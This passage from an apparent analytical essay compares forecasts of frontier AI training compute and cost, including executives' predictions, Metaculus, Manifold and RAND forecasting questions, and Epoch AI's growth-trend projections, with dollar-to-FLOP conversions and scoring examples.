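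The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed* reports a more cautious prediction from Suleyman, that AI agents would need two more model generations and up to 100 times more computing power to work consistently. GPT-6 Astra took about 43 times GPT-4's training compute, so his estimate was off by a factor of about two at most. However, he was describing what reliable agents would require and did not say when anyone would train such a model.

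Suleyman's later figures also conflict with the 2023 forecast of a thousandfold increase, which implied 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP. In an essay covered by Developments Today's *A prominent AI executive is making the case against the slowdown thesis*, he put current frontier models at more than 10^26 FLOP, which he presented as a trillionfold increase since 2010 and evidence that growth was not slowing.

### Anthropic's billion dollars

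In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic pitch deck for investors. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company planned a "frontier model", tentatively called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. Building it would require spending a billion dollars over the next 18 months. Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years.

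The billion dollars had to cover more than the training run, including staff, experiments, failed runs and chips that Anthropic would go on using afterwards. Anthropic also estimated in the deck that the model would need on the order of 10^25 FLOP. At GPT-4's cost per operation, a run of that size would have cost between $19 million and $29 million, or 2 to 3 per cent of the billion.

A billion dollars would have been far too high as a forecast of the cost of one training run. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $50 million, that forecast would have been 20 to 50 times too high. Amodei added that training Sonnet had not involved a larger or more expensive model.

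The compute figure was about right. Epoch estimates 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both came out within the 18 months. A forecast given only to the nearest power of ten is fairly easy to get right, and GPT-4 had already used twice the forecast compute before Anthropic wrote the deck. Still, the FLOP figure was a much better guide to Anthropic's next models than an estimate made by converting the billion dollars into compute.

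"Ten times more capable" has no score, because Anthropic attached no unit or test to it.

### Converting the cost of a run to FLOP

To convert dollars to training compute, a scorer needs the cost of running one chip for an hour, its peak speed and its utilisation:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ cost per chip-hour

Suppose an H100 costs $30,000, its owner writes it off over four years of continuous use, and servers, networking, buildings and electricity double that cost. Each chip-hour then costs about $1.70. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a dollar buys 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP, so a billion dollars buys 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

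Other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers:

| What the billion dollars pays for | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A run at the leaked cost of GPT-4 ($63 million) | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| A run at Cottier and colleagues' cost for GPT-4 ($40 million) | 5.3 × 10^26 |
| A run on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic | 8.3 × 10^26 |
| A run on H100s in 8-bit arithmetic | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| A run at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost ($20 million to $50 million) | 0.7 to 1.8 × 10^27 |
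| Buying H100s and their supporting equipment, then using them for one 100-day run in 16-bit arithmetic | 5.7 × 10^25 |

As with GPT-4, the result depends most on whether the money buys the hardware or only time on it. A billion dollars buys about 16,700 H100s with their supporting equipment. If spent only on chip time, it pays for about 15 times as much compute as those chips would perform in 100 days. The compute figure in the Claude row is also less precise than it looks, because Epoch inferred it from benchmark scores.

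A billion-dollar run can therefore use more or less than 10^27 FLOP, depending on the chips and number format. We can't work out when a run will exceed that threshold from a forecast that gives only a dollar figure.

Suleyman said in the 2023 interview that each chip generation gives roughly two to three times as many FLOP per dollar as the last. By this method, GPT-6 Astra's training run would have cost about $1.1 billion at H100 prices, or $360 million to $540 million if its chips improved on the H100 by that much.

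Suleyman also dismissed talk of a $10 billion training run as bad arithmetic and said such a run was "five years away, at least", which means September 2028 or later. He clearly meant the cost of the run itself, because he objected that nobody could fit $10 billion worth of training into six months. The forecast is still open, but he is on course to be right, since the largest reported run cost an estimated $1 billion or so at most.

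His forecasts about the cost and size of training runs were hard to reconcile, though. With the same improvement in chips, a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute would cost $8 billion to $13 billion in 16-bit arithmetic, or about half that in 8-bit. He expected such models within three years, yet said that multibillion-dollar training runs were farther away than people realised. So far, events have supported his forecast about cost more than his forecast about size.

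### Zuckerberg's tenfold Llama 4

On Meta's earnings call of 31 July 2024, just after the release of Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg said that the compute needed to train Llama 4 would probably be "almost 10x more than what we used to train Llama 3" (Meta 2024). He wanted Llama 4 to be the most advanced model in the industry in 2025.

The forecast implied 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times Epoch's figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch's preliminary estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, only 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so the forecast was about seven times too high. Behemoth was still in training when Epoch compiled its list in mid-2025, but Epoch based its estimate on the model's parameter count and dataset size, so the run would have had to change greatly to reach the forecast.

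The list contains no other Llama 4 model above 10^25 FLOP. Training any smaller version that Meta had released by then probably took at most about a quarter of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Meta could afford the run that Zuckerberg described. A run of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $460 million by the H100 conversion above. Meta expected capital spending of $37 billion to $40 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and ended June with $58 billion in cash and securities.

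It is less clear whether Meta had enough hardware. Digital Trends reported that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. In a March engineering post, Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 GPUs each and a plan to have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. One of those clusters would have taken about fifteen months to perform 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have taken less than four months, and Meta expected to own more than three times that many. But Meta would have had to connect them, and in June 2024 Patel and Nishball had found no single building ready to power 100,000.

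Zuckerberg seems to have known that demand for the chips was uncertain. He said on the call that he would rather build capacity too early than too late, because new data centres take so long to prepare. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said Meta would keep its infrastructure flexible so it could move training capacity to serving AI products or ranking content when those uses were more valuable. Shareholders therefore had good reason to treat the tenfold figure as a plan for capacity that Meta might use for something other than training.

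### Musk's dates for Grok 5

Musk said at the Baron investment conference on 14 November 2025 that Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model for Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He gave the model about a 10 per cent chance of achieving artificial general intelligence. At the end of 2025, xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

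xAI had still not released Grok 5 in early December 2026, so that date was at least eight months early. Musk had expected a wait of at most four and a half months from the conference. The real wait is already almost three times as long.

He hadn't named a compute figure, but the parameter count allows a rough estimate. If Grok 5 used the same share of its parameters for each token as Grok 3 and trained on the same amount of data, doubling the parameters would double Grok 3's compute to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If the data also doubled, compute would quadruple to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Had Grok 5 been released on time, it would therefore have matched GPT-6 Astra's compute about five months before OpenAI released that model, and might have been the first model above 10^27 FLOP.

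Musk had some reason for confidence. xAI had launched its first large cluster, Colossus 1, in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and had released Grok 3 only six months later. On 8 April 2026, a week after the first-quarter deadline had passed, Musk said that the company's next cluster, Colossus 2, was training seven models at once, including one with six trillion parameters and another with ten trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5.

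Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in the world and names SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as its owner. According to a SpaceX regulatory filing cited by 凤凰网, Colossus 2 supplies computing power to Anthropic as well as Grok, and the agreements with Anthropic cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about three months at 40 per cent utilisation. xAI may have rented them out because it wasn't ready to use them, or renting them out may have slowed Grok 5 by leaving it with fewer chips.

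Software probably contributed to the later delay. Musk said in December that his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the programs for training, reinforcement learning and serving users. If they finished shortly before he said so, they started between April and June, too late to explain why xAI missed the first quarter.

xAI also put effort into smaller models. In June 2026 Musk announced private testing of Grok 4.5, built on a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, as reported in IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). That is half the size of the base for Grok 3 and Grok 4. A model with 0.5 trillion parameters was then handling Grok's everyday work on X, Musk's social network.

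Musk promised in the same announcement to release a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. By early December, Grok's version number had risen only from 4.5 to 4.8, and several versions of 4.8 were still in beta. xAI seems to have missed that schedule as well, although version numbers are an imperfect count of new models.

It is too early to judge Musk's latest estimate. On 10 November 2026 he conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and said that Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months. That would mean a release in January or February 2027.

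### Whether existing hardware made forecasts better

Company heads with working clusters did not clearly forecast better than those who had only money or plans. If hardware were the main source of error, they should have.

| Forecast | Hardware | Reported outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2023: a model of about 10^25 FLOP | Still raising the money | 1.6 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 | About right |
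| Suleyman, September 2023: an Inflection model of 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP by March 2025 | 6,000 H100s running and 22,000 planned | About 10^25 FLOP | 210 times too large |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024: a Llama 4 model of almost 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Two clusters of 24,576 GPUs, with 350,000 H100s planned | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, preliminary | 7 times too large |
| Musk, late 2025: Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | Colossus 1, with Colossus 2 running by April 2026 | Unreleased in December 2026 | At least 8 months early |

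Anthropic had the least hardware but made the most accurate forecast, mainly because it predicted a modest amount of compute. Zuckerberg had far more chips than Suleyman, and his forecast of size was off by far less. But he was also forecasting the next model in an existing series, whereas Suleyman expected a small start-up to overtake the whole industry. Musk had the most computing power and forecast over the shortest period, but missed his date by a wide margin. These four cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of already having a cluster.

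These forecasts suggest a limited use for hardware counts. Multiplying Inflection's planned chips by their speed and the available time was enough to reject Suleyman's forecast on the day he made it. The same calculation would not have ruled out Zuckerberg's forecast or Musk's, because their companies had, or would soon have, enough chips. Those forecasts went wrong later because of decisions and engineering problems that a chip count doesn't measure.

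### Fundraising and private knowledge

All four companies had reasons to sound ambitious. In its deck, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Suleyman had announced a $1.3 billion funding round a little over two months before his interview. Musk spoke at an investment conference, and Zuckerberg had to justify heavy capital spending to shareholders.

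Compute also attracts researchers. According to Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that people were excited to join Meta because it had everything needed to build leading models. He also promised Meta's new superintelligence team "unparalleled compute". He said this a year after the Llama 4 forecast, so it is only indirect evidence about his motives in 2024.

These incentives are consistent with the direction of the errors, since all three failed forecasts were too large or too early, but they don't explain everything. Suleyman played down the prospect of a $10 billion run in the same hour that he promised a hundredfold model. He also supplied the chip counts that undermined his claim, which a speaker who wanted only to impress investors would probably not have done. Anthropic had the most direct financial motive, yet its compute estimate was sound. Its prediction about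 competitors held up poorly. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

The best argument for trusting company heads is that they know things outsiders don't. Anthropic's recent disclosure supports this, since outsiders had been overestimating Claude's training compute and the company knew the real numbers. But a company head can know the size of a model already designed without knowing what the company will do in 18 months. In September 2023, Suleyman could not have known from his private information that he would be working for Microsoft by the following spring.

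A company may reschedule even its next training run for reasons unrelated to chips. Anthropic, for example, decided to delay its next pretraining run until January, and Amodei wrote in his 30 November essay that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei presented the essay as the second part of a September call to slow AI development, so he had an interest in showing that a company could feasibly wait.

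Kaplan explains that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed going further, with each developer setting limits based partly on pretraining loss and not crossing them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. A developer that adopted such limits could be unable to predict when it would start a larger run, even if it had the chips, power and money.

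## Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms collect predictions from many people and publish a combined figure. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities or ranges and earn points for accuracy. On Manifold, they bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. Every question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding what happened. If a platform can't apply those rules, it may annul the question, and nobody is scored.

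Users of these platforms were mostly more accurate than the heads of AI companies. The users' forecasts of cost and cluster size for 2023 were off by less than a factor of two, and their cost forecast for 2025 also looks reasonable. The questions about 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP are harder to score, because most depended on someone announcing or estimating a compute total.

### Forecasts of size

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) opened in January 2021 and drew 77 forecasters before it closed in March 2025. A petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

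For one early date, the median forecast was 16,980 petaFLOPS-days (1.5 × 10^24 FLOP). Metaculus recorded a result of 13,500, so the forecast was about a quarter too high. At another time, Metaculus displayed a result of 321,000 for the same question, which is 19 times the forecast. But the forecasters' score was positive and identical in both cases, and such a large miss would be unlikely to earn a positive score. The higher number equals 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, not far above GPT-4's total, and probably belongs to a later date.

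For the last date in the series, the median was 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days, or 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The middle half of the forecast ran from 6.1 × 10^26 to 9.5 × 10^28 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra has already passed the bottom of that range. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Astra's level, it would reach the median in early 2028. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, it would get there around the middle of 2031. Metaculus plans to resolve the question at the end of 2030. If that is also the last forecast date, the faster growth would reach the median almost three years ahead of the forecast, and the slower growth would reach it slightly late.

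Another Metaculus question, with more than 90 forecasters, covers the highest estimated training compute in each of several years, measured in FLOP. In 2025 Metaculus displayed 5 × 10^26 FLOP beside the question without saying which year the figure was for. If it was for the end of 2025, it was almost exactly right, since it matches the estimate for Grok 4. It would be ten times too high for 2024 and a little over half of Astra's total for 2026. Even as a forecast for 2025 it required little foresight, because xAI had released Grok 3, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, before Metaculus displayed the figure.

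Questions about other measures of size, such as parameter count, are a poor guide to training compute. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026* (Barnett, 2020) drew 203 forecasters, who gave a 90 per cent chance. Metaculus resolved it Yes in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. A separate question covered only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and its forecasters gave a 15 per cent chance. The restriction to dense models explains most of the difference, because a model that uses few of its parameters at a time can be enormous and still take relatively little compute to train.

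Forecasters also underestimated the number of chips. On Metaculus' *How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model*, the median forecast for the end of 2023, from only seven people, was 27,900 GPUs, with the middle half between 23,650 and 33,550. The recorded result was 50,900, or 1.8 times the median. By late 2025 the figures shown alongside Barnett's question were 200,000 GPUs for 2024 and more than 300,000, the top of the scale, for 2025. If those 300,000 chips were H100s, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The largest reported run of 2025 used about half that, so an estimate of training compute based on even a perfect forecast of cluster size would have been too high.

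### Forecasts of cost

Forecasters in an earlier contest, held before GPT-4 appeared, expected little spending on large AI experiments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in previous contests). One question was how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, according to Hadshar, who analysed the results with the institute.

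Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, more than two months after OpenAI had secretly finished training GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the run cost $40 million, already more than the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million and Google's Gemini $191 million. The Gemini figure is 5.5 times the superforecasters' median and 3.2 times the experts'.

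The forecasters had reasons for their caution. Some pointed out that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, and others expected the industry to have a harder time raising money. One team thought a shortage of text would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Another noted that an older trend implied spending of $200 million to $1.5 billion by 2021, far more than anyone had spent. That trend had failed, but the tournament's participants overcorrected. They also underestimated AI progress more broadly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6 per cent.

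After GPT-4's release, forecasters expected much higher costs. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) opened on 19 June 2023 and had 25 forecasters. The forecasts below, in millions of dollars, are those that Metaculus displayed in October 2024:

| Year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60 | 128 | 214 | 178 |
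| 2024 (probable) | 222 | 379 | 566 | Open at the time |
| 2025 (probable) | 625 | 873 | 1,000 or more | Open at the time |
| 2030 (probable) | 919 | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more | Open at the time |

The first row must be 2023, because the question opened that June and already had a result by October 2024. The other years are an inference. The similar question about clusters covers 2023, 2024 and 2025, and this one closes at the end of 2030. A trader commenting on Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* also described the Metaculus forecast for the period before 2026 as ten times GPT-4's cost. Based on GPT-4's leaked cost, that is $630 million, which is closer to $873 million than to $379 million. But the comment may be much older than the table, and based on Cottier and colleagues' cost for GPT-4, the same multiple is $400 million, which is closer to $379 million.

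The 2023 forecast was good. According to Metaculus, 17 people contributed to it, and the result was 1.4 times their median and inside the middle half of their distribution.

The later medians must be converted from dollars to FLOP to compare them with the largest runs. At the H100 rate of 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $379 million buys 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about six times the largest estimate for any model released by the end of 2024. Grok 3 exceeded the forecast amount less than two months into 2025, so the forecast was much better on timing than on size.

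On the same conversion, $873 million buys 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 1.4 times the estimate for Grok 4. In 2025 Metaculus displayed a lower figure of $734 million, which would reduce the error to a factor of 1.2 if it referred to the same year. The size of the error depends heavily on the assumed price of compute. At GPT-4's leaked cost per operation, $873 million buys only 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, about 40 per cent less than the estimate for Grok 4.

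The date of the first billion-dollar run also depends on prices. Benaich (2023), in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2023*, launched that year's edition of an annual industry survey on 12 October. It predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion to train a single large model, which TIME (2023) listed among the survey's predictions for 2024. A year later the authors graded the prediction a miss and added "let's give it another year", according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

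It is unclear whether another year was enough. Grok 3 would have cost about $550 million at the H100 rate and $1.35 billion at GPT-4's leaked cost per operation. If Grok 3 was the first billion-dollar run, the original prediction was only a few months early. At the H100 rate, no run before GPT-6 Astra comes close to $1 billion, and with cheaper newer chips even Astra may have cost less than $500 million. The prediction would then be about two years early and still unfulfilled.

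The result changes again if the cost includes buying the hardware. On the assumptions used earlier, Meta's 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 would have cost about $980 million with supporting equipment, so Meta came very close to meeting the prediction in July 2024. The authors' grade makes sense only if they meant the cost of the run itself, or if they lacked the figures to decide.

Manifold traders had the same difficulty. In *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024*, the creator counted only new spending on staff, data, electricity and hardware for the model in question. In December 2024, traders were still only 73 per cent sure that there had been none. Some had warned that company accounts don't separate training from other costs, that a failed run might never become public, and that a developer could complete a run long before announcing it.

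### A threshold that the government had to declare

Metaculus' question *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) concerned the 10^26 FLOP threshold and had a deadline of the end of 2025. It opened on 15 February 2024 and drew 32 forecasters, and its forecast stood at 90 per cent. Metaculus annulled it on 20 January 2025.

That was the day President Trump revoked the executive order containing the threshold. Frazier (2025) noted in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that the revocation also undid federal work on testing frontier models. Metaculus had another question, *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), on whether a president would revoke or materially change the order before November 2028. Its 31 forecasters had put the probability at 88.5 per cent, and it resolved Yes on the same date. The shared date strongly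 suggests that Metaculus annulled the first question because the government had dropped the rules under which it might have made the declaration.

Suppose a forecaster in February 2024 saw a 90 per cent chance that some developer would train a model above 10^26 FLOP before 2026, and entered 90 per cent on Metaculus because they expected the government to report it promptly. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 then passed the threshold ten months before the deadline.

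One common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. The same forecaster, equally right about Grok 3, could have received any of three results:

| What happened to the question | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The government declares that Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 |
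| The order stays in force, the government makes no declaration, and Metaculus resolves No | (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 |
| Metaculus annuls the question before xAI releases Grok 3 | None |

The last row describes what happened, with four weeks between the annulment and the release. The outcome in the second row was also a real possibility, because the Commerce Department could have kept companies' reports confidential.

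Annulment also makes the 90 per cent harder to interpret. Suppose forecasters thought there was an even chance that a president would revoke the order before any declaration, and a 90 per cent chance of a declaration if the order survived. The overall chance of a declaration would be 45 per cent. But if they expected Metaculus to annul the question after a revocation, they would be scored only if the order survived, so their best forecast would be 90 per cent.

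The community may have reasoned this way. It gave high probabilities both to a declaration by the end of 2025 and to the order being ended or amended by late 2028. Those forecasts are compatible if people expected the declaration first. That sequence looked less likely after Trump's election victory in November 2024, so some forecasters may not have accounted for revocation.

### Forecasts of a 10^27 run

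The main question about 10^27 FLOP opened on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's platform on 17 September 2025 and closes on 1 June 2027. Forecasters give separate probabilities for American and non-American developers, and both can resolve Yes. To qualify, a model must have a publication date of 31 May 2027 or earlier.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the consensus on 17 December 2025 as 81 per cent for an American developer and 55 per cent for a non-American one, up from 79 and 54 per cent ten days earlier. The American forecast still looks reasonable a year later, since GPT-6 Astra is at or near the threshold and almost six months remain.

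The 55 per cent looks much too high. All the largest estimated runs since GPT-4 have come from American companies. A Manifold market about China sets a threshold only a tenth as high. It resolves Yes if, before 2027, credible media report a Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP and give a valid calculation of its FLOP count.

Commenters on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* discussed what a Chinese training run of 10^27 FLOP would take. One assumed the run would use Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that performs 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and costs about $15,000. At 40 per cent utilisation over six months, the run would need about 1.07 million chips, which would cost $16 billion, and probably nearer $30 billion with cooling and other equipment. The commenter thought a determined China could manage it by linking many sites, but still expected a chip shortage to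 hold such projects back.

Manifold traders were too optimistic about an earlier deadline. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026* takes its questions from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In October 2025, its traders gave a 57 per cent chance that a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP would exist by the end of that year. The largest estimate for any 2025 model is half that much compute. In February 2026, after the deadline had passed, the market still showed 28 per cent. Some traders may have thought a later estimate could show that a 2025 model had qualified. Others may not have returned to the market, which had only about 60 participants.

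Release dates were no easier to forecast. In February 2026, traders on the general market for 2026 AI news gave a 99 per cent chance that xAI would release Grok 5 that year, but it had not done so by 5 December. The market's creator did better on compute, judging it unlikely that Epoch would estimate any run above 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. Astra's estimate is less than a fifth of that.

### Outcomes that rest on an estimate

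RAND will settle its question with a developer's own statement if there is one, even if Epoch's estimate differs, and otherwise with Epoch's estimate. If neither is available and Epoch has stopped publishing estimates, RAND will consult experts and other research organisations.

This order makes sense, since a developer knows things that Epoch has to infer. But RAND has not specified whether post-training counts. Astra is so close to the threshold that including post-training could determine how the question resolves, and OpenAI would be free to choose whether to include it.

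RAND also accepts Epoch's estimates regardless of Epoch's confidence in them, so a "speculative" figure would count as much as a high-precision one. An entry of 1.1 × 10^27 would resolve the question Yes and one of 9 × 10^26 would not, even though Epoch can't reliably tell those two runs apart.

When a developer releases a model without compute figures, RAND waits for Epoch. If the model qualifies, RAND resolves the question as of the model's publication date and discards later forecasts. Suppose OpenAI announces in March 2027 that Astra used 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP. RAND would date the American answer to Astra's publication, which would be September 2026 if Epoch's database uses the date of the first release. Someone who in October studied the reports about Astra's hardware and correctly raised their forecast to 95 per cent would get no credit for the change.

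Under a separate clause, RAND will void the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened used at least 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 came out two months before the opening date and is estimated to have used half that much. If the question were voided, all forecasters would lose their scores, including those who had suspected that the biggest runs were larger than reported.

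In June 2025, traders in Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5* put 60 per cent on 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP or more, at least nine times the later estimate of about 5 × 10^25. The market divides possible totals into bands and resolves on OpenAI's figure or, failing that, the first credible estimate in Epoch's database. The GPT-5 estimate sits on the boundary between the two lowest bands, to which traders had given 1.1 and 10 per cent. An estimate exactly on a boundary goes into the higher band, so the market would resolve to the higher of the two if Epoch enters 5 × 10^25 and to the lower if it enters 4.9 × 10^25.

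Some markets lack any estimate that could settle them. Manifold traders bet on whether, before 2026, any leading language model would use more FLOP for fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, than for pretraining. The deadline passed without an answer. One trader suggested Grok 4 as the strongest candidate but called the evidence weak. In January 2026 the creator reopened the market until the end of the year and offered to settle it as soon as somebody produced the relevant FLOP numbers from a 2025 run. If nobody does by then, it will resolve as not applicable.

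## Projections from the growth trend

The simplest way to forecast the largest training run is to assume that training compute will keep growing at its past rate. A projection starting from GPT-4's release put the first 10^26 FLOP run in March 2024, eleven months too early, and the first 10^27 FLOP run in September 2025, at least fourteen months too early. The compute it projected for February 2025 was still within 15 per cent of Grok 3's estimated compute, but by September 2026 the projection was almost five times too large.

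### How fast training compute grew

The usual growth rate comes from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers models released between 2010 and May 2024. Epoch recommended four to five times a year as a summary of recent growth and as a starting point for forecasts. It fitted exponential curves to several groups of models:

| Group | Period | Growth per year | 90 per cent interval |
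|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier models after a slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |

A notable model is one that is highly cited, advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or has many users. A frontier model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

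Epoch was unsure why growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. One possibility is that early experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could scale them up quickly, while runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. The estimate of the slower rate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind Go-playing systems that spent most of their compute simulating games. Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year.

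To check the range of four to five times a year, Epoch started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 and had trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10^25. GPT-4's estimated training compute lies between the two. But Epoch had fitted its growth rates to data that included GPT-4, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the range than it seems.

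A fairer test uses only data available before GPT-3. From that data, Epoch found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4's training compute is near the middle of that range, but the top is almost nine times the bottom.

### Whether the growth could last until 2030

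In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether developers could physically keep increasing training compute fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is about ten thousand times GPT-4's training compute, an increase similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four possible bottlenecks would allow:

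| Bottleneck | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Does not apply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

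Epoch expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Its calculation for power started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts at peak, counting its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute as Llama. But Epoch expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double the work done per watt, and training runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

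Epoch then estimated how much power one company could obtain. If American data-centre capacity grew 15 per cent a year, it would rise from 40 gigawatts to about 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might control a third of that and devote 80 per cent of its share, or 8 gigawatts, to one run. That is only a little more than the 6 gigawatts the run would need, and the company would have to link data centres in different regions.

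Epoch AI's more recent *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt cluster of 3.7 million Grace Blackwell GPUs, running for 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation, would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP. A 5-gigawatt campus running for 300 days would therefore perform 7.5 × 10^28. Reaching 2 × 10^29 on the same power would require chips 2.7 times as efficient, which would take four years at the 28 per cent annual improvement that Epoch measured between 2010 and 2024.

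Data looked less restrictive, since the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of distinct text and Epoch thought images, video and audio might triple the data available. The latency limit comes from the time a signal takes to pass forward and back through the network at each training step. Adding chips lets a developer process more tokens in a step, but beyond a certain point the extra tokens improve the model less and less. A larger model then needs more steps, which must run one after another however many chips are used.

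Epoch was judging what would be possible and left open whether anyone would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required, so a much smaller record in 2030 would not prove it wrong. Slow growth since Grok 3 has not put the target out of reach, but compute would have to grow 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9 × 10^26 FLOP to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. If it kept growing 1.5-fold a year, as it has since Grok 3, the largest run by then would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly forty times less than Epoch thought feasible.

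### The trend as a baseline

A forecast from the trend needs only a starting size, a starting date and a growth rate. With GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, its release on 14 March 2023 and growth of 4.6-fold a year, the forecast is:

training compute after t years = 2.1 × 10^25 × 4.6^t

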